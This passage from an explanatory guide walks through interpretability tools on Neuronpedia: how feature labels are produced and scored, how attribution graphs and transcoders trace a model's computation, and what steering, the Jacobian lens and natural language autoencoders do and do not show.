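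The choice of texts matters as much as the choice of model. Paulo and colleagues gave their labelling model 40 passages of 32 tokens each. Labels based only on the strongest activations were often concise and accurate for those passages but did not fit the feature's weaker activations. Labels based on passages drawn evenly from the whole range of activation strengths could be too vague to be useful.

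### How labels get their scores

Some labels have a score. All the common scoring methods test whether another language model can use the label to predict when the feature fires, but the model's task differs from one method to another.

Simulation, OpenAI's original method, works like the scoring in the Neuronpedia game and measures the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, the model only has to decide whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. EleutherAI's version uses 50 passages on which the feature fires, spread evenly from weak to strong activation, and 20 random passages on which it doesn't. Fuzzing is similar, but some tokens in the passages are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the label.

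EleutherAI uses a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to illustrate the two ways a label can be wrong. The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers every case in which the feature fires, but low precision because it also covers many in which the feature doesn't. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't". Simulation tends to overrate broad labels, because a scoring model that predicts a response to every "stop" can still correlate well with the feature's actual activations.

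A label that is too broad can also score well on random passages, because most of them don't contain "stop" and the label correctly excludes them. To expose the mistake, the test needs sentences such as "The bus stop is closed".

The score in Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* is the average of two rates:

score = ½ (share of active texts judged correctly + share of inactive texts judged correctly)

A model that always answers yes gets every active text right and every inactive text wrong, so it scores 0.5. The page gives the settings as 100 active and 100 inactive texts, but *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found 20 active texts and only 5 inactive ones in stored runs for GPT2-Small. With only 5 inactive texts, one wrong answer on an inactive text lowers the score by 0.1.

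Chen also found that the number of marks could reveal which texts were active. The software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the inactive texts and 1.9 in the active ones. For feature 24047, every active text had one mark and every inactive text had two, so anyone who noticed could answer all 25 items correctly without reading the label. Over about 1,000 runs, a rule that only counted marks scored 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Chen had given the rule the number of marks in the inactive texts. A version without that information still scored higher than the models on 500 new features, 0.902 to 0.844.

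When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, the Llama model's average score hardly changed, so the language models may not have been counting marks. Still, a rule that ignores the label can score higher than 0.84, which makes that score less impressive than it sounds. Chen recommends publishing the best such rule's score next to the label's own, and checking that the scoring model does worse when given a label from another feature. A student can try the second check by asking a classmate to predict a feature's responses from another feature's label.

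### Testing a label by hand

The text box lets a reader check a label without relying on any of these scores. A good first test is to paste in one of the page's own top texts, see how strongly the feature responds, and then shorten the text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found that many features stopped firing on their own examples when only the nearby words were left. If that happens, short test sentences will make the feature look worse than it is.

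The reader next writes the test sentences and decides which ones fit the label before seeing any results. Otherwise, the reader might dismiss a sentence afterwards because its result doesn't match the label. Readers should record their results in a notebook or spreadsheet, because Neuronpedia doesn't save one-off tests of a feature.

In a hypothetical example, a student tests a feature labeled "homework" on 20 sentences that mention homework and 20 that don't.

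| | Feature fires | Feature stays at zero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence fits the label | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sentence doesn't fit | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Sensitivity is the share of fitting sentences on which the feature fires, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of firings that come from fitting sentences. The feature fired 13 times, and 12 of those sentences fit, so precision in this sample is 92%. (EleutherAI uses "precision" for the label, treating it as a prediction of the feature. Here the feature is the detector, and the label says what it should detect.)

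The 92% depends on the student's decision to make half the sentences about homework. Suppose that only 1% of real sentences mention it, and that the feature behaves as it did in the test. Out of 10,000 sentences, the results would be:

| | Feature fires | Feature stays at zero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence fits the label | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sentence doesn't fit | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The feature now fires on 555 sentences, only 60 of which mention homework, so precision falls to about 11%. Sensitivity is still 60%, because it is measured only on sentences that mention homework. Similarly, when doctors screen for a rare disease, even a small error rate among healthy people can produce more false alarms than real cases.

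The general formula, with s for sensitivity, a for the false-alarm rate and b for the share of sentences that fit, is

precision = sb / (sb + a(1 − b))

With s = 0.6, a = 0.05 and b = 0.01, this gives 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0495), or about 0.11.

Forty sentences are too few to estimate these figures precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 39% to 78%, and one false alarm in 20 gives an interval of about 1% to 24% for the false-alarm rate. Even if sensitivity is exactly 60%, that range of false-alarm rates means precision in real text could be anywhere from 3% to 40%. A student who saw no false alarms still could not conclude that precision was 100%, because a feature that misfires on 5% of sentences has a 36% chance of producing no false alarms in 20.

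A reader couldn't have worked out either figure from the top texts. If the page displayed the 20 strongest of the 555 firings, and the feature fired more strongly on homework than on anything else, all 20 texts would mention homework and the page would look flawless. The 495 false alarms would rank lower, and the 40 homework sentences that the feature missed would not be in the ranking at all. Even if the feature had missed 70 homework sentences, the remaining 30 could have filled the page.

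A reader can check the test against the activation density. The invented feature fires on 5.55% of sentences. If sentences average 20 tokens and the feature fires on at least one token each time, the density must be at least 0.28%. Suppose the page shows 0.010%, as it does for the GPT2-Small feature. At that density the feature can fire on at most 0.2% of such sentences, so something in the calculation must be wrong for ordinary text. Perhaps homework is rarer than the student assumed, or perhaps the 20 sentences without homework were unusually tricky. Tricky sentences are the best way to find where a label stops working, but estimating how often the feature misfires requires a large random sample.

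The eight misses are harder to interpret. The feature may respond unreliably to homework, or the label may be wrong and the feature may respond reliably to something narrower. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labeled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate it at all, but texts written to fit a more specific label, which named the Dart programming language and some of its terms, activated it strongly. Another feature, labeled as third-person singular verbs, turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles. In both cases, a student who computed sensitivity from the original label would have mistaken a bad label for an unreliable feature.

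Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the label. They collect 15 texts on which a feature fires, have a language model write 10 similar ones, and count how many of the new texts make the feature fire. In their preliminary trials, adding the automatic label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to make the feature fire, apparently because some labels were too general. The researchers also had people compare new texts that had not made the feature fire with the originals, without saying which was which. The judges rated 79% of these new texts "indistinguishable" from the originals, close to the 83% for real examples, so in those cases the features had missed texts that looked right to a person.

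A class can do a small version of this with the text box. One student reads the top texts with the label covered and writes ten new sentences like them, and another writes ten from the label alone. If the feature fires on most of the first set and few of the second, the label is probably wrong. If it fails to fire on many sentences in both sets, the feature may be unreliable, or the students may have overlooked what the top texts have in common. Bloom and Lin found a feature whose pattern would be easy to overlook. It seemed to fire on women's names, but it fired most strongly on the second piece of a name that the model had split in two, such as the "ole" in "Carole". It didn't fire on "ole" by itself.

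## What does an attribution graph show, and what does it leave out?

An attribution graph covers many features on one prompt, unlike a feature page, which covers one feature across many texts. In Neuronpedia's example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could reach the answer, Austin, by first identifying the state as Texas, which the prompt never names, or it could have memorized a link between the two cities. The answer alone doesn't show which it did.

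Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method for producing attribution graphs at Anthropic and described it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two Anthropic fellows, then led work on an open-source version called circuit-tracer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced circuit-tracer and the Neuronpedia interface on May 29, 2025, and noted that the graphs only "partially" reveal a model's steps.

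### A stand-in for the MLP layers

The first step is to replace the model's MLP layers with transcoders. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it learns to produce an MLP's output from that MLP's input rather than rebuild its own input.

A per-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and imitates that layer's MLP. A cross-layer transcoder also reads from one layer, but its features can contribute to the imitated output of that layer's MLP and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders. The first Gemma graphs on Neuronpedia used per-layer transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project.

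The model still runs with every MLP replaced, but its answers often change. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small research model with 18 layers, using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They chose prompts on which the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest tokens. The 50% figure therefore applies to one small model on fairly hard text, not to Claude or the Gemma graphs on Neuronpedia. In a replication on GPT2-Small, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy.

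A copy that gives a different answer can't explain the original's answer, so the software corrects the copy for each prompt. It runs the original model, subtracts each transcoder's output from the true MLP output, and adds the difference to the copy as an error term. It also reuses the attention patterns from that run, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the normalization scaling factors.

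The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original model, though only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. This match isn't evidence that the transcoders approximate the MLPs well. The outputs would match even if a transcoder always returned zero, because the error term would then contain the MLP's entire output.

### Calculating an edge

With the attention patterns and scaling factors held fixed, each feature's effect on a later one is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

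A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the source's activation on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the amount that one unit of the source adds to the target's sum, before the target's activation function decides whether it fires. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a Gemma 3 model that also reads images, gives the weight for per-layer transcoders. In the notation used so far, it is

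w(s→t) = **d**ₛ · (**J** **e**ₜ)

**d**ₛ is the source's decoder direction, and **e**ₜ holds the target's encoder weights. The matrix **J** describes the combined effect of the fixed attention heads and the residual stream between source and target. An edge is large if the source is very active and its direction, after passing through the fixed parts of the model, lines up with the target's encoder weights. A cross-layer feature has a separate direction for each layer it writes to, so the weight of an edge from it is a sum over those layers.

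Suppose feature 3 from the earlier toy example, with direction (0.6, 0.8) and a value of 6, is a transcoder feature. The target feature is on a later token, and one attention head passes on half of what is at feature 3's token. If the target's encoder weights are (2, 1), the weight between the two features is 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 1. Multiplying this by feature 3's value gives an edge of 6 × 1 = 6.

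If the target also receives 3 from a word in the prompt, −2 from another feature and 1 from an error term, and there is no added constant, its sum is 6 + 3 − 2 + 1 = 8. The edges into a feature always account for the whole sum. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who describe the circuit-tracer library, write that earlier methods were slower or less exact. Some researchers switched off features one at a time, which takes a separate model run for each, and others used faster approximations.

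A finished graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. By default, circuit-tracer includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95% of the probability.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the software ignores the signs of the edge weights and rescales the weights of the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. It then multiplies the weights along each path to the output and adds up the products.

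Suppose "Texas" features supply 60% of the input to the output "Austin", and "Dallas" features supply half of the input to "Texas". The path from Dallas through Texas then has an influence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If Dallas also has a direct edge to Austin with a weight of 0.1, its total influence is 0.4. These influence scores ignore sign, so a feature that pushes against the answer can rank as high as one that supports it. Readers need to check the sign of an edge before concluding that a feature helped.

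With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues kept the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remained. This typically left a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They admit the thresholds are arbitrary. The table gives their results for a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group". Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph, other than error nodes.

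| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A student who lowers the pruning threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 gets a graph half the size, and could easily conclude that the mechanism itself is simpler. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* lists the pruning settings as optional, so an uploaded graph may not show how much its maker removed.

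Fifty-five nodes are still hard to follow, so people group them by hand into "supernodes". In another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. They put the three in one box because only the word's first letter, D, mattered there. Other groupings are more debatable, such as their "Michael Jordan" box, which includes a feature that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on the basketball player's name. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. Two careful people can therefore draw different diagrams from the same graph.

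### From Dallas to Austin, and to Sacramento

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its simplified diagram, "Dallas" features lead to "Texas" features, and "capital" features lead to "say a capital" features. Both paths lead to "say Austin". Other edges bypass the "Texas" features, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

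Researchers from five organizations later found the same combination in Gemma-2-2B, the much smaller model traced in Neuronpedia's Dallas graph. In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe "Texas" features that activate before "say Austin" features, and direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

On Neuronpedia, a visitor can click on any node to see which nodes contributed most to it and which it contributed to, next to the feature's top texts and promoted tokens. Visitors can pin the nodes that seem important, then label and group them in a smaller diagram. This diagram is a hypothesis about the real model, because the graph describes the corrected copy. Since August 2025, visitors have been able to test it by steering the groups from the same page. Lin reported these results when announcing the feature:

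| Change | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "capital" group | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" group | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

All three results fit the diagram. Without the "capital" step, the model names the state. Without "Texas", it still names a state capital, but the wrong one, New York's. The California result is the most convincing because a crude intervention can easily spoil an answer but is much less likely to produce the correct answer to a different question. Lin called the first two results "pretty strong evidence" for the hypothesis, though not proof.

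A visitor can repeat the Sacramento test by clicking "Add Feature", searching for a feature about California, and choosing a token and a strength. Lin advises choosing features from later layers, but a late feature might promote "Sacramento" directly, whatever the question, which would also explain the original answer. To check this, the visitor can add the same feature to "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is". If the answer becomes Los Angeles, the feature probably stands for the state, but if it becomes Sacramento, the original test provides little evidence about the "capital" step.

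In Anthropic's more careful version of the test, Lindsey and colleagues took their California features from a matching prompt about Oakland and turned down the Texas features at the same time. Claude answered "Sacramento". The swaps that needed stronger steering were all to places other than US states.

Ameisen and colleagues had a lot of freedom in how they ran these experiments. They often had to push features to a negative multiple of their original value, because setting them to zero changed too little. They also added new features at strengths well above normal, and usually reported the choice of layers that gave the largest effect. With attention held fixed, their procedure almost guarantees that changing one feature will affect the next one as the graph predicts, so effects further along the chain and on the model's final answer are better evidence.

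### Why did the model look there?

In the toy calculation, an attention head passed on half of the source's signal. The graph treats that half as given and doesn't explain why the head attended to the source's token, which is sometimes most of what a reader wants to know.

Ameisen and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Haiku a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not how it found the right word to copy. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" for many such prompts.

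Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added some of the missing information. An attention head gives each pair of tokens a score, which depends on the activation at the token doing the looking (the query) and at the token it might look at (the key). If both activations are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, plus some terms for constants and errors:

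score = Σ fᵢ gⱼ (**d**ᵢ · **W** **d**ⱼ) + …

Here fᵢ and gⱼ are the values of a query feature and a key feature, **d**ᵢ and **d**ⱼ are their directions, and **W** is a matrix specific to the head. The pairs of features with the largest terms contributed most to the head's attention to that token.

In the Aunt Sally passage, the important heads appeared to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers then suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the first "Sally", but only in the calculation of where these heads attended. Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the World War II question, the heads attended to 1945 because of "correct answer" features on it. Kamath and colleagues couldn't find out how the model had computed those features, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

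A drawback of their method is that it uses SAEs instead of transcoders, so effects that pass through an MLP are no longer exactly linear. Also, a high score for one token doesn't fully explain why the head attended to it, because all the tokens compete for attention.

Neuronpedia's 2026 tool also replaces the attention layers. It uses units called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which come from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). In that paper, researchers combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and got a clear graph of how the model continues repeated text, but the model was too simple to show much else. According to the project page for OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, the team introduced "Complete Replacement Models" on February 12, 2026, which combine Lorsa and transcoders in larger models.

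Neuronpedia added these graphs in April, with a new version of the Dallas example. According to Lin and colleagues, triangles stand for attention units and circles for transcoder features. Clicking on a triangle shows the query and key features that contributed most to which token the unit attends to. Readers of the Qwen3-1.7B graphs can use this to answer questions like the Aunt Sally one, but the answer now depends on two learned approximations instead of one.

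A more drastic option is to retrain the model so that its attention is simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares a retrained model with the ordinary GPT-2. The retrained model needed on average 3.4 times fewer attention heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs to account for 90% of an edge. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads were enough, down from more than forty. These graphs are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

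### Errors and missing features

An error node has no feature page and no incoming edges, only outgoing ones, so a reader can't trace a path back past it. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which Claude refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

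The replacement score is the share of influence that a reader can trace from the output back to the prompt without passing through an error node. Completeness is more lenient because it scores each step separately. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", a graph made with a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph made with per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

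Long paths help explain the difference. If a fifth of the input comes from errors at every step, a reader can trace 64% of the influence over two steps but only 41% over four. Per-layer graphs tend to have longer paths than cross-layer graphs. In another example, the average path was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder.

Newer designs have raised the scores a little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), published in November, tests a transcoder that can vary the number of features it uses from layer to layer. Averaged over 100 prompts, it scored 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than a version that uses the same number at each layer. An older design came second on replacement even though it imitated the MLPs least accurately of the four in the test. It had more active features per token, 452 compared with 360, so influence had more paths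 that avoided the error nodes. A higher score can therefore come with a more crowded graph.

A normal attribution graph also leaves out inactive features, even if their inactivity produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question is about someone well known. To explain why the model stated a made-up answer as fact, a researcher has to know why these features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A Neuronpedia user can similarly compare the graphs for a famous name and a made-up one, looking for features that appear in only one of them.

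### The same answer by a different route

The corrected copy could still reach its answer in a different way from the real model. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the research model, one at a time, on 20 prompts, and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked every effect correctly. In a separate test, they made the same changes to the copy and to the real model. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers, so a short chain in a graph is more trustworthy than a long one.

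Cross-layer transcoders can also hide steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer graph reduced this path to features at the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But it also left out a series of steps in the per-layer graph where Copenhagen and Denmark features took turns strengthening each other. If the model does work that way, the cross-layer graph is less faithful to it than the per-layer graph.

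Goodfire tested the method on a problem researchers already understood much of. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT2-Small tends to continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain neurons promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's graph included features that activate most strongly on texts involving larger numbers, and finding them didn't require the laborious experiments of the original study.

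The features were less tidy than the neurons, though. The one that contributed most to the answer "18" strongly promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favor 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another responded only to starting years from 6 to 14. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, and the texts that activated it most included phrases such as "pros and cons". Goodfire selected all of these features using a single prompt, and suggests that combining several might give a cleaner result.

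Arithmetic has raised similar doubts. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show something more like a lookup table, with features for particular combinations of digits. Transcoders learn to preserve information but not its geometry, so the table may be partly a product of the method. The researchers also describe a graph as an "execution trace", a record of one calculation. It can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not, by itself, how the model adds in general.

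*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes Anthropic's replacement score, despite its name, as a measure of how well transcoders imitate MLPs. To test whether the copy could replace the model, researchers have to compare the outputs of the two without error terms. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that extra training brought the copy's outputs closer to the original's but didn't improve the replacement score. The 2026 paper also argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", which raises the question of whether the dictionaries are needed at all.

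### How often does a graph explain anything?

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough judgement by the people who built the method, using a transcoder with 30 million features and an interface that they say takes time to learn. They also say the cases they published are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model was doing. A beginner who gets a confusing graph from a new prompt hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

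By August 2025, visitors had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, and researchers at several organizations had reproduced many of the original findings. But open models may be harder to learn from. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that behaviors and mechanisms in small models are often less "exciting" than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that in many cases error nodes block the important paths.

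The choice of models has grown since then. Neuronpedia added Qwen3-4B in August 2025, at first with a limit of 64 tokens per prompt. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced graphs for Gemma 3 and a version of circuit-tracer that works with any model in Transformers, a widely used software library (*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). Someone still has to train transcoders for each new model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a modest cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU, and that training one for the 9-billion-parameter version takes more than 3,800 hours.

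## What do steering and plain-English readouts prove?

Attribution graphs take practice to read, but anyone can follow a steering demonstration such as the one with the "cats" feature. Neuronpedia's newest tools are just as easy to follow because they turn activations into words. Both provide evidence about the model, but usually for a weaker claim than newcomers infer.

### Adding a direction

The simplest form of steering is one addition:

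**h** → **h** + α**v**

Here **h** is the activation at some layer, **v** is a direction such as a feature's decoder direction, and α is a coefficient the user chooses. A negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

In the earlier toy example, the activation was (4, 5) and feature 1 had the direction (1, 0). Steering with α = 4 gives (8, 5), and α = 40 gives (44, 5). Most language models rescale an activation to a standard length before the next layer uses it. Rescaled to length 1, the original activation is about (0.62, 0.78), and the two steered ones are (0.85, 0.53) and (0.99, 0.11). Steering changes only the first number, but after rescaling, the second falls from 0.78 to 0.11 when α = 40. In a real model, a large coefficient can similarly leave little of what the model had computed about the text, which is probably one reason heavily steered models stop making sense.

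Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the damage from steering 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, using coefficients from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 for all 29 features. It dropped sharply beyond that range, and in some cases the model became unusable. The range applies only to that study's scale, so a strength of 5 on Neuronpedia may have little effect or ruin the output.

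### Three claims, three tests

People often take the "cats" demonstration as proof of three different claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The direction affects the output | Compare it with a random direction of the same length |
| The label describes the effect | Measure the effect on other subjects as well |
| The model normally uses the direction this way | Turn the feature down on an ordinary prompt where it is already active |

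Anthropic's 2024 study bears mainly on whether a feature's label predicts the effect of steering it. The researchers steered 29 features within the safe range and gave the model multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social and political bias. When they raised the coefficient of a feature called "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5, the gender bias score rose by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, though a reader might expect from the label that the model would become less biased.

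Steering with an anti-abortion feature increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected from its label. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic had chosen the features by the texts that activate them, and a feature's effects may not match those texts. Some of the side effects may also have occurred because the researchers steered the model while it was reading the question as well as while it was answering.

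Steering with a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall score on one bias test by about 3% without making the answers less accurate. But in a small side experiment, ordinary written instructions worked about as well as steering and had comparable side effects.

In AxBench, the Stanford project on Neuronpedia's list of releases, SAEs steered models less well than simple baselines, including just asking for the concept in the prompt. This is a good reason not to choose SAE steering for controlling a model in practice. The features may still be meaningful, because a feature can be good at detecting a concept but poor at producing it. A class that steers a model toward cats should also try typing "talk about cats" and compare the replies.

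The percentages from 2024 are now mostly of historical interest, because they describe 29 features out of millions in a model that Anthropic has replaced several times. Results from one model also may not carry over to another. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested several steering methods on models that earlier studies hadn't covered and found that the methods' performance varied widely. The gap between what a feature responds to and what it does persists in newer models, and recent research has begun to explain it.

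### Two features for "green"

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) described two transcoder features that look almost the same. Both fire on the word "green", mostly in computer code, promote tokens related to green, and are active when the model reads "What is the color of grass?" Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changes nothing.

The researchers found the difference by looking at which later features each one feeds into. The feature that changed the answer connects to features for naming colors, including one for saying "green". The other connects to features for writing colors as hexadecimal codes. Suppressing it did change the answer when the researchers asked a different question, the hex value of green. The answer went from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

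They then collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information given to Claude | Score |
|---|---|
| Top texts | 0.457 |
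| Top texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top texts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the top texts and promoted tokens, which a Neuronpedia feature page also shows, Claude did little better than chance. Even with all the information, it ranked the right feature about second out of four on average. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by choosing features that look alike, and ten groups is a small sample. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

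Students can learn more by suppressing features as well as boosting them. Turning up a California feature until the model outputs "Sacramento" shows what that feature can do, but the feature wasn't part of the original calculation. Suppressing "Texas" on the Dallas prompt is a better test of what the model normally does, because the "Texas" features were already active.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which produces the ranked list of words, improves on an older method called the logit lens. The logit lens takes the calculation that produces a feature page's promoted tokens and applies it to a whole activation. It ignores the layers after that activation, so it works poorly early in the model, where a direction may not yet have the meaning it has at the end.

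Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, account for the missing layers with a matrix **J** for each layer. They calculate how a tiny change to the activation at one token would change the last layer's residual stream, both at that token and at every later one. Then they average the result over many tokens and 1,000 prompts. The lens computes

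scores = **U** · norm(**J** **h**)

where **U** is the output matrix and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling.

Suppose the output matrix's list is (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "web", and an activation in a middle layer is (0, 3). The logit lens gives "web" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 0. But if the later layers usually move the second number into the first position, **J** turns (0, 3) into (3, 0), so before rescaling "spider" scores 3 and "web" scores 0.

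Because of the averaging, the list shows the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, rather than only the next word. For the earlier question about a spider's legs, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers even though the model outputs only "8".

To test whether the model uses that word, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" part of the activation for "ant", and the answer changed to "6". On 50 questions of this kind, with a replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. The "ant" direction might already contain some "6", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model works out the animal before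 the number.

They also tested a single swap on several questions. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. Most failures occurred where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly.

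### Words the model doesn't use

A word can appear in the lens without affecting the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever they asked about it. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude named French as the language of the passage. It also answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. For that task, the model must have been using information about the language that the swap didn't change.

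A readout can also miss information that the model has. Claude can continue a text whose lines are all about the same length and break its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must be keeping track of the length somehow. Yet no numbers appear in the lens unless the question requires a count. The lens's word directions never captured more than 10% of an activation's variance.

Gurnee and colleagues list other limits. The lens can name only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Roughly the first third of the layers give mostly noise, the last few show little except the next word, and some lists from the layers in between make no sense. The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of human consciousness, but the researchers take no position on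 whether models have experiences.

Independent tests have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and found that a lens made from only ten short prompts seemed to work well. But *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Both results could be right, because GPT-2 is far smaller and older, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have the same structure. The GPT-2 test also found that a fixed part of the scores tends to favor common tokens, so a common word near the top of a list may have little to do with the activation.

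The choice of lens matters too. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used Neuronpedia's ready-made lenses for Qwen and Llama models but its own lens for Gemma, because Neuronpedia's Gemma lens came from the base model and the paper studied the version trained to follow instructions.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces whole paragraphs. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes an explanation in English. The reconstructor sees only this explanation and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer according to how close the reconstruction **ĥ** comes to the original:

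reward = −‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on short summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude saw the original text and guessed what a language model reading it must be "thinking about". The NLA's explanations keep the style of these summaries. By the end of training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

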